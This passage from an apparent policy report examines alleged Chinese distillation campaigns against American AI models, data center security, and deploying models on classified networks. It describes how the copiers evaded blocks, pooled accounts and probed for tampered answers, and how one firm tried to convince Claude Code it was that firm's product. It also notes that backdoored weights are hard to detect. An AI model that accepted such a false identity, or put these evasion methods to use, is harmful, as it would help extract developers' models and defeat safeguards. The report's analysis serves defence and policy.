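| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, multi-step tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics |
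| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models and three Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT-5 models | Coding, multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The companies allegedly spread their requests over many routes, including developers' own APIs, cloud providers and services that resell several models. Some requests went through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide a customer's location and charge a fraction of the official price.

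The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Developers set a flat monthly fee on the assumption that most subscribers will use the service lightly, so accounts running day and night yield far more answers per dollar than ordinary use. StepFun allegedly spread requests evenly across a pool of employee accounts.

When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers they received to detect whether a developer was deliberately making them worse. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

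### Do the dates fit?

Some of the published details cannot be right. The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. At most three of the 12 were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", a name the agencies use for an unclear model. Claude 3.7, for example, is one of the 12, but Anthropic didn't release it until February 2025.

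DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of V3 until December 2025, and it could have trained those on newer American models. The agencies' dates would still not fit, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, all after the period the agencies give.

The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2, the model it was supposedly improving, in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have improved only a later version.

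Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a license that lets anyone use them. The list also includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

The accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers could be true, but the timeline is short. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon disabled it worldwide because of the Commerce Department's export controls. Kimi K3 was out by late July, so Moonshot had less than two months. That was enough time to collect answers for the last stages of training, but not to build the whole model on them.

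The mistakes do not clear the companies, which several American developers had already accused. But the agencies' section on attribution lists only model names and abilities, without account records or sample requests, and outsiders can judge the classified evidence only by how carefully the agencies prepared the public part. The agencies also repeat Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so the advisory is not wholly independent confirmation of the developers' accusations.

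The claim of official Chinese involvement rests on even weaker evidence. The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and that knowing about a campaign is different from directing it.

The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's own paper explains, which is a simpler reason than the one the agencies give. They do not estimate how much the distilled data would have added.

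### The replies

None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). DeepSeek had said earlier that V3 learned from data collected on the web and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to a Reuters story carried by Shepparton News. Any developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of ChatGPT's writing without intending to, because people post a great deal of it online.

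China's government answered in general terms. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own efforts. The commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Neither ministry addressed the accusations about particular companies or pointed out the impossible dates.

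### How much a copier gains

Kratsios conceded in NSTM-4 that distilled copies do not match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Research on distillation supports this claim, with qualifications.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap with it on tasks that the collected answers did not cover well.

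Results improved once researchers could train on a model's reasoning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47 percent. DeepSeek's copying was legitimate because it owned the original model, but the method works equally well on someone else's model.

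A copier may need far fewer examples than that. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning from a Google model. They also made the trained model reason for longer before answering. It solved 57 percent of the problems on the same exam, roughly twice as many as the model they started from.

Both student models were already capable before the distillation began. Distillation can cheaply add skills to a good model but works poorly for creating one from nothing, so a developer still needs chips, data and competent engineers. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could have improved particular skills considerably, but they could not account for everything DeepSeek's models can do.

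On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". He is right that a model trained only by imitation rarely surpasses the one it copies. But a company can distill a model to catch up and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which does not limit its model to the original's abilities. Anthropic said some copiers collect tasks for this kind of training.

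Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. Congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, describes a Z.AI model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. None of these figures shows how large the gap would be without distillation. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argued in the spring, the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company. The agencies later called it the "critical core", which may be correct, but they did not publish the evidence needed to check the claim.

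### Detection

The agencies' first recommendation is to look for suspicious patterns. According to CyberInsider, these include consumer subscriptions with the traffic of a large business, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, round-the-clock activity, and one account used from many internet addresses.

Many honest customers fit these descriptions. A company that has just automated its customer service may go from no use to maximum use in a day. A researcher comparing models sends thousands of similar questions, much as a distiller does.

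Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest accounts if distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, the number Anthropic reported in February. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 22,800 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. For nine in ten flagged accounts to belong to distillers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 4,000.

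Developers can do better by looking for groups of accounts that share payment details or send synchronized requests. This makes large campaigns harder to run, but it will probably miss a careful copier who wants only a few thousand answers. The s1 experiment suggests that such a copier could still gain a lot.

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, a technique that had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning. A developer can apply such a rule without guessing who is a distiller, but the rule also inconveniences programmers who edited conversations for legitimate reasons.

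### Secretly altered answers

In their second, more troubling recommendation, the agencies advise developers to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation, for example by making the reasoning shallower, varying the style, or sending the request to a weaker model. The developers would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account.

Altered answers can waste a distiller's time and money. They work least well when the distiller can automatically check for bad answers and filter them out, for example by running code to see if it fails. They may do more damage to training data made up of legal advice or essays, where mistakes are harder to spot.

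The same subtlety makes the method dangerous to honest users. The companies accused in the advisory allegedly test answers for signs of tampering, so a change has to be good enough to fool specialists. A hospital engineer who is wrongly flagged has no chance of noticing it. She may pay full price for a shallow analysis and act on it, believing it is the best the model can produce.

CyberInsider describes the measure as meant for high-confidence cases, and some of the suggested changes, such as giving a different but correct line of reasoning, would not harm an honest user. The agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. But developers first have to recognize these researchers and evaluators, and a researcher's traffic can look just like a distiller's. A researcher who isn't recognized could unknowingly test a weakened model, which might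 pass or fail a safety test only because it was weakened.

Developers should first try slowing a suspicious account or asking its owner for proof of identity. These measures delay honest customers but let them know what is happening and object. If developers do alter answers, they could at least avoid altering answers to medical and other high-stakes questions, and have a person review each flagged account.

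### Sharing intelligence, and the antitrust problem

When a copier divides a campaign among Claude, GPT and Gemini and reaches each through several cloud companies, no single developer sees all of it. The third recommendation is that developers, cloud providers and resellers share what they see. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts and passes on their payment details, OpenAI can look for those details before the copier moves to GPT.

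Information sharing is probably the most useful of the three recommendations, because a match between companies also reduces false alarms. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have. Section 4(c) partnerships could organize the sharing.

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle. If three leading developers agree to shut out the same customer, they may look like a cartel organizing a boycott. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the rules allowed.

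Just Security expects that courts would allow companies to share narrow information about attackers' methods and fake accounts, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. Companies' lawyers will still be cautious without clearer guidance. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one on sharing cybersecurity information, and that Congress then write protection for these exchanges into law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is an uncertain substitute because it may not cover distillation.

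A statement of this kind would require almost no government resources. It should cover facts about attackers and leave each company to decide whom to ban, so that developers cannot use "distillation" as an excuse to exclude a legitimate competitor.

### Chips, sanctions and bills

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thinks this approach is too weak. He finds the promises in NSTM-4 reasonable but compares them with measures that failed to stop twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He argues that distillation is so valuable to Chinese developers that they will work around whatever the Americans do. He would tighten export controls on advanced chips. NSTM-4 did not mention these controls, and he suspects this was because the White House wanted to avoid a quarrel before Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping.

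His case for chip controls is sound for training. DeepSeek failed to train V4 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and went back to Nvidia's. But a copier needs almost no computing power to collect answers, and the s1 student model trained in less than half an hour on 16 advanced chips. Chip controls would limit how good a student model a Chinese developer can build, but they would not stop the developer from adding a few skills with little computing power.

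Sanctions would increase the penalty for being caught distilling a model. The Commerce Department could put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Z.AI was already on that list, as Zhipu, but the agencies still accuse it of distilling billions of tokens by mid-2026. Listing a company does little to stop it from becoming a customer under a false name.

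Blocking sanctions are harsher because they would freeze a company's American assets and bar most dealings with it. Just Security favors starting with the Entity List and escalating if the campaigns continue, but warns that blocking sanctions would also affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

The administration has so far held back for diplomatic reasons. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had declined to put DeepSeek on the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with China. In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, Bessent threatened sanctions for intellectual property theft. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation.

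The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on April 22. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies behind these campaigns and the resellers that help them, and it would require a public list of attackers. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to impose blocking sanctions. Cloud companies have objected to the likely cost of checking their customers.

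The bill had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a milder bipartisan proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for developers.

The public list may be the most valuable part of the House bill, because officials would have to state which company did what and how much it gained. They would also have to update their assessment every year, with time to check the dates. The House Homeland Security Committee's report of November 20 suggests that they should examine American firms too. It finds that these firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, and a ban on false accounts would not cut off that supply.

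## Protecting commercial data centers

An attack on a data center can stop a model for everyone who uses it, whereas theft and distillation leave the original working. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 lists better physical and cyber security for "our Nation's data centers" as an optional form of help but describes no measures. "Our Nation's" could mean data centers on American soil or ones that American companies own anywhere. The phrase also covers data centers unrelated to AI, but officials would presumably start with the sites that train and run frontier models, because section 4(c) is about the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies".

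### What an attacker could want

A large AI data center contains tens of thousands of chips or more, mounted in racks of servers. A full rack of recent Nvidia chips draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes, and turns nearly all of it into heat. Pumps and chillers carry the heat away. Transformers lower the voltage of grid power, and batteries and generators take over if the grid fails. Small industrial computers called controllers run the pumps, circuit breakers, fire suppression and door locks.

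| Aim | Likely targets | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Steal weights or equipment | Storage servers, loading docks, delivery trucks | Limits on outgoing data, guards, tracking of shipments |
| Spy on customers | Management networks, firmware, network equipment, staff | Encryption, separate networks, checks on suppliers and staff |
| Alter a model | Stored weights and the software that loads them | Digital signatures, two-person approval |
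| Stop the site | Cooling and power controls, substations, water supply, the building | Isolated controls, manual overrides, backup power, a second site |

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the server is off. Technicians use it to remotely restart a machine or replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. An intruder who reaches the network linking these controllers could do the same to thousands of servers. Spyware in the firmware can also survive a disk wipe. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, management software that several server makers use, to its list of flaws that hackers were exploiting. The flaw let hackers skip the login. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the management network off the internet and buying servers that reject firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature.

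Signatures also help protect models from tampering. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it, and each server checks the fingerprint before loading the weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The check can't detect changes an intruder made before the developer signed the fingerprint.

An attacker can stop a data center by disabling its cooling pumps, which makes the chips overheat within minutes and shut down. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, cites an attack in October 2026 on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to discard stock. Temperature cutoffs that work independently of the network would protect a data center's hardware from a similar attack, but they would not keep the data center running.

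An attacker could also target the local water or power company, which may have few security staff. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank, describes how the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Across many such intrusions, the group apparently wanted to be able to disrupt services in a conflict over Taiwan. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that an attack on a water system or substation could take down AI that other critical sectors depend on.

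An attack on a data center can also disrupt the power grid. According to the American Security Project, hackers who controlled a data center's workload could make its demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, possibly setting off failures across the grid. An accident in Virginia in July 2024 gives some support to this worry. After a fault on a transmission line, about 60 data centers switched to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators avoided a blackout, but they had not planned for such a loss.

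Employees and contractors can get past many of these defenses. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Cloud services that hold federal data must meet physical security rules under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for such services, but those rules don't cover sites with only private customers. The vetting help in section 4(c) could therefore be useful if it covers electricians and cooling technicians as well as the developer's own staff.

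### The Gulf attacks of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). AWS described only the two sites in the Emirates as "directly struck," though some later accounts count all three as direct hits. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before.

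Drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking, payments and other services. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (*Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates region offline, so a customer with a spare copy in only one other zone could lose both copies. Engineers usually plan for zones to fail independently, as they would in a fire or equipment failure, but an enemy can deliberately hit several at once.

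Iranian state media said Iran struck the AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE to investigate whether they supported American military and intelligence work. The damage to civilian services is well documented, but the military effect is unknown. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to the newsletter article *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

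The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the very largest. Fences and cameras do little against such an attack. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that large data centers are hard to hide and extremely costly to defend against military weapons. Spreading the work over distant sites is a cheaper protection. DW reports that a fire at a data center in Strasbourg in March 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same building.

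### Sabotage, intrusions and suppliers in the United States

HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged* describes the best-documented plot against an American data center, Seth Pendley's 2021 plan to blow up a site in Virginia. Pendley told an FBI informant that he hoped to destroy about 70 percent of the internet, an estimate that was far too high because no single site carries most of the internet's traffic. The plot failed when he tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee, who gave him fake ones. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

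Attackers have done more damage to the power grid than to data centers. In April 2013, gunmen shot 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and caused about $15 million in damage. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. A large data center with one substation might not have that option, and a replacement transformer can take years to arrive.

The American Security Project also claims that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers. It gives no dates, locations or details of damage, and its footnote cites a *Wired* article about police warnings. Other recent violence was aimed at people. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center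 on April 6, 2026, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers".

Ordinary thieves also target data center construction sites. *Thieves Are Now Targeting AI Data Center Construction Sites for Copper* (Prada, 2026) reports that investigators recovered two stolen trailers containing $1.3 million of data center supplies. Copper theft adds expense and delay, but stolen equipment is a worse problem if it later comes back through a reseller, because someone could have tampered with it.

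There is little evidence of foreign tampering. American companies buy circuit boards, optical network parts and cooling equipment from Chinese manufacturers, but the American Security Project names no case of anyone finding a hidden spying device in them. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon firmly denied the most famous allegation, a 2018 Bloomberg story about Chinese spy chips on Supermicro server boards, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The worry is still reasonable, because inspectors can easily miss an altered chip and a supplier can add harmful code later in a routine update. Tracing who writes and delivers updates is therefore at least as useful as inspecting parts.

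In May 2024, Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell land it was using to mine cryptocurrency within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe this as a shutdown over fears of surveillance. In the order, Biden referred to equipment that could help with spying but did not claim that anyone had used it that way.

As with thefts of weights, there may be other physical intrusions that companies did not have to report.

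### What "national security asset" means

Commentators often describe AI or its data centers as national security assets. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, for example, calls AI a "strategic national security asset". The phrase does not appear in NSPM-11 and has no legal effect by itself. People who use it may be speaking figuratively, may want soldiers to guard data centers, or may mean something in between.

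| Possible meaning | Does it apply to commercial AI data centers? | Instrument | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political language | Yes | Speeches, plans and commentary | Attention, but no money or duties |
| Part of the "AI technology stack" | Mostly | NSPM-11, section 6(d) | Defines the scope of "AI security"; no duties for private owners |
| Critical infrastructure | Partly, through existing sectors | National Security Memorandum 22 (2024) | Federal advice, warnings and free services |
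| Military protection | Apparently not | No public order | None beyond the general defense of the country |

The definition of the stack does not mention power or cooling, although "related infrastructure" and "etc." could cover them. A cautious official would treat both as included, since servers need them to run.

Biden's NSM-22, *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (White House, 2024), formally defines critical infrastructure as assets and systems vital to the nation and lists 16 sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for it. AI data centers are not one of the 16. In House testimony on April 29, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, treated data centers as part of the communications and information technology sectors, for which CISA is responsible. They therefore have some critical infrastructure status, but nobody has the specific job of protecting them.

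At the same hearing, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the current framework leaves unclear which agency should understand the risk, coordinate with industry or lead the response to an attack, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Britain gave data centers their own critical infrastructure designation in September 2024, and MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that all the witnesses favored doing the same.

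Designation would help operators get free cybersecurity software, support after an attack, and tailored threat intelligence, as CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains. It could also help apply a 2022 law under which critical infrastructure companies are to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. But CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* notes that this law sets no minimum security requirements. An agency would need authority from another statute to impose them.

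Former officials disagree about how much a new sector would achieve. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at Homeland Security, predicted a bureaucratic turf war over who would lead it. Bob Kolasky, once head of CISA's risk center, expects AI companies and data center operators to get the designation eventually, but said the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they work. CISA might achieve most of the benefit with a smaller change, naming the few dozen AI sites whose loss would matter most and giving each one a contact. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, seems to favor something similar. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he wants to focus on "crown jewels" instead of broad sectors.

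Military protection is a much larger step, and neither NSPM-11 nor any other public order appears to assign troops or air defenses to a private data center in the United States. Federal law generally forbids companies from shooting down or jamming drones themselves. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centers as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects the largest campuses to become high-value targets. If that prediction is right, the Pentagon will eventually have to decide which campuses it would defend in a war, and operators would want to know before choosing a location.

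### Earlier federal conditions

The government once had a more direct way to secure some commercial sites, which was to set security conditions for leasing federal land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for privately built AI data centers. Developers had to accept standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which also covered model weights. These conditions did not apply on private land, where companies build most data centers.

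Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with one intended mainly to speed up permits. His AI Action Plan, released the same day, also emphasized fast construction but included some security measures. It called for keeping foreign adversaries' communications technology, including software and relevant hardware, out of American AI infrastructure. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. According to the American Security Project, the government had not produced those standards by June 2026.

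Biden attached conditions to leases developers wanted, while Trump's plan set goals and NSPM-11 offers help. Conditions are more reliable, because a company that ignores them can lose its lease. The Energy Department can still set them. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, and as the landlord it can write security requirements into the contracts. It is also one of the four leads under section 4(c), so it could test defenses at these sites before recommending them more widely.

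### New sites, old sites and the cost of delay

A data center is much easier to secure before it is built. WilmerHale advises developers at the planning stage to find out who designs, makes, programs and updates their power, cooling and network equipment, and who ultimately owns each supplier. They should also identify every system that can communicate with the outside. Once the site is running, replacing a suspect cooling controller may mean shutting down the servers it cools.

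The White House's *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (2025) counts an existing government data center as new if its owner substantially upgrades its power, cooling, physical security or computing equipment. A similar rule for commercial sites would make operators improve security when they were already replacing equipment. Some might postpone an upgrade to avoid the rule, but an AI company that puts off buying new chips soon falls behind its competitors.

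Delaying a data center after its chips have arrived is expensive. Suppose a site has $6 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. Each month they sit idle costs the owner about $100 million in lost value, so nobody will want to stop work over a suspect pump controller. Checking the controller before ordering it might take an engineer a few days.

However, construction is often delayed for reasons other than security. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and it names power supply as the biggest constraint. A developer waiting two years for a grid connection can check its suppliers in the meantime without delaying its opening. But the shortage might also tempt the developer to buy whatever transformers or batteries it can get soonest, without checking carefully where they came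 from.

NSPM-11 does not specify who should pay to secure private sites. The same think tank estimates that the country needs to spend an additional $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion on computing capacity. The defense spending would be small by comparison, at most 0.4 percent of the computing spending. But the $2 billion estimate relies on a general guide to data center prices, so the true cost could be much higher, especially if it includes defenses against drones.

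Operators should pay for fences, guards and isolated controls, which protect their own business and cost little compared with the chips. Public money makes more sense for protection against a foreign military, or for a stock of spare transformers that many sites could share, because no single company would buy enough of either.

A complete second site is the most expensive protection, and developers need it less for training than for serving customers. A company that saves its progress every three hours loses at most three hours of training in a sudden power cut, and can resume when the power returns. But a hospital that depends on a model needs another data center to take over at once. Only about 1 percent of data center capacity is vacant, which leaves little room for such backups.

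A second site also conflicts with the advice to keep weights in fewer places. The developer can store an encrypted copy there and keep the key elsewhere until it needs the model. That protects the copy in storage, though starting the model will take longer in an emergency.

### Sites abroad

If "our Nation's data centers" means only those on American soil, section 4(c) would not have covered the Amazon sites that Iran hit. Even if the phrase includes data centers abroad, the section authorizes help but does not commit the government to defending them. The American Security Project finds that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to privately owned American data centers in other countries, or who is liable if a war disrupts them.

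The host country has to provide most of the protection. It controls the airspace, the police and the power supply, and it may object to American officials inspecting a building on its territory. The NSA could still warn the owner about a threat, which requires no access to the site.

Sharing a building creates another risk. Shah and Feldman point out that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same commercial data centers abroad, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. Locked cages and cameras help, but the building's owner has keys to the cages. For its most valuable models, a developer would do better to rent the whole building or keep the weights in the United States and serve foreign customers over the network.

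### Since June 2026

In July, the Department of Homeland Security, which has no role in section 4(c), introduced ANCHOR-CI, the clearest public step since Trump signed NSPM-11. The program lets CISA quickly gather companies and officials to deal with a new cyber threat, and it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors. It could bring AI data centers into the system without waiting for a new sector, though CyberScoop does not link it to NSPM-11. Kolasky considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the arrangements the administration scrapped in 2025.

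The September advisory on distillation and the NSA's December statement about foreign spies concerned models, research and people more than buildings. The lead agencies may be helping particular sites in private. The rules that WilmerHale highlighted for developers in October, on foreign investment, sensitive data and exports, all rest on other authorities. They can apply to investors and suppliers whether or not a company joins a partnership. But they mainly control who may own, buy or access something, and would not stop a drone or a saboteur with a valid badge.

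Security measures have also become part of the local fights over data centers. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made public a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centers. A critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was an attempt to "demonize community opposition". The Inquirer could not independently verify the document.

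Someone who complains about water use at a zoning meeting is no more likely than anyone else to bomb a substation, and collecting thousands of such complaints makes a real threat harder to find. Police would do better to look for threats, attempts to buy explosives and people testing a site's defenses. Section 4(c) does not authorize monitoring a data center's opponents, but officials who regard the building as a national security asset may find such monitoring easier to justify.

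Secrecy could cause similar trouble. An operator has good reason to hide the layout of its control network and the location of its backup fuel, but much less reason to hide how much water and electricity the whole site will use. Residents need to know those totals before they vote on the project.

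## Securing the government's own AI systems and computing sites

Trump can give orders about the government's own data centers, but he can only offer help to private ones. In NSPM-11 he ordered five products to secure the government's systems: a computing roadmap, exchanges of data and models, baseline security practices, standard testing methods and a governance policy. All were due by October 3, 2026. The memorandum describes each in a sentence or two, so officials could meet the deadlines with weak products.

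### How a model reaches a classified network

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so analysts on it cannot query a developer's commercial servers, and the model's weights have to be brought onto the network. The developer packages the weights with the software that runs them and signs the package digitally. Staff then carry it across on an encrypted drive or send it through a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside. Nothing can travel back through the diode, so an intruder cannot use it to take secrets out.

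Security staff check the signature and scan the software before loading a model. They can also require a file format that holds only numbers, since some older formats can run hidden commands when opened. But nobody can reliably tell from a model's billions of numbers whether someone trained it to misbehave in a rare situation.

A senior official then reviews the whole system, including the hardware and the network, and signs an authorization to operate, which makes the official answerable for the remaining risk. The building needs its own approval. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building with controlled entry, alarms and protection against eavesdropping.

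Developers usually monitor their commercial services for misuse and can fix faults within hours, but they can do neither from their own offices when a system is on an isolated network. Because the logs contain classified questions, the agency has to do the monitoring itself or bring in company engineers with security clearances.

Each new version of the model must go through much of this process again. If a developer releases a model every two months and approval takes three, users always have a model that is three to five months old. Switching suppliers can take longer. After its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon began moving classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael estimated that about 90 percent had moved by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a military intelligence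 system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier, so the delay varies a lot between systems.

Heavy restrictions can also create a security problem, because staff who find the office tools much slower will be tempted to put government work into a commercial product. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that they could not build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps) on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, or use the platform inside an email inbox. Other users may have had more access, since in July the platform's task force was training sailors to build agents.

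### Why secure sites are scarce

Many secure buildings date from before the AI boom and have too little electricity. At 120 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, a building with 2 megawatts to spare could run at most 16 racks, or 1,152 chips, with almost nothing left for cooling. That may be enough to run a model for answering analysts' questions, but not to train a frontier model.

Isolation also wastes capacity. A commercial cloud company can give idle chips to another customer within minutes, but chips holding Top Secret data cannot simply switch to a Secret network. NSPM-12 lists four levels at which civilian agencies may need classified cloud services. If five agencies each built separate hardware for all four levels, they would need 20 clusters, and many of the chips would be idle at night.

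Builders of a SCIF need approved plans and vetted or supervised workers, and the technicians who repair the chips usually need clearances. A part that has stored classified data cannot go back to the manufacturer for repair, so the operator may have to destroy it and buy another.

CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI companies, announced on July 30 that it would run its cloud inside SCIFs (secure facilities for classified information) for military and intelligence customers. Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, concludes that "the constraint is not chips but clearance". That fits this deal, since CoreWeave already had the chips and needed a partner who could get the approvals. For a much larger site, power would probably be as hard to get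 as clearance.

### The computing roadmap and the test range

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 orders a roadmap that "should" include high-security computing facilities and a test range, so officials can comply without building anything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) nevertheless credits the memorandum with "driving the buildout" of such facilities.

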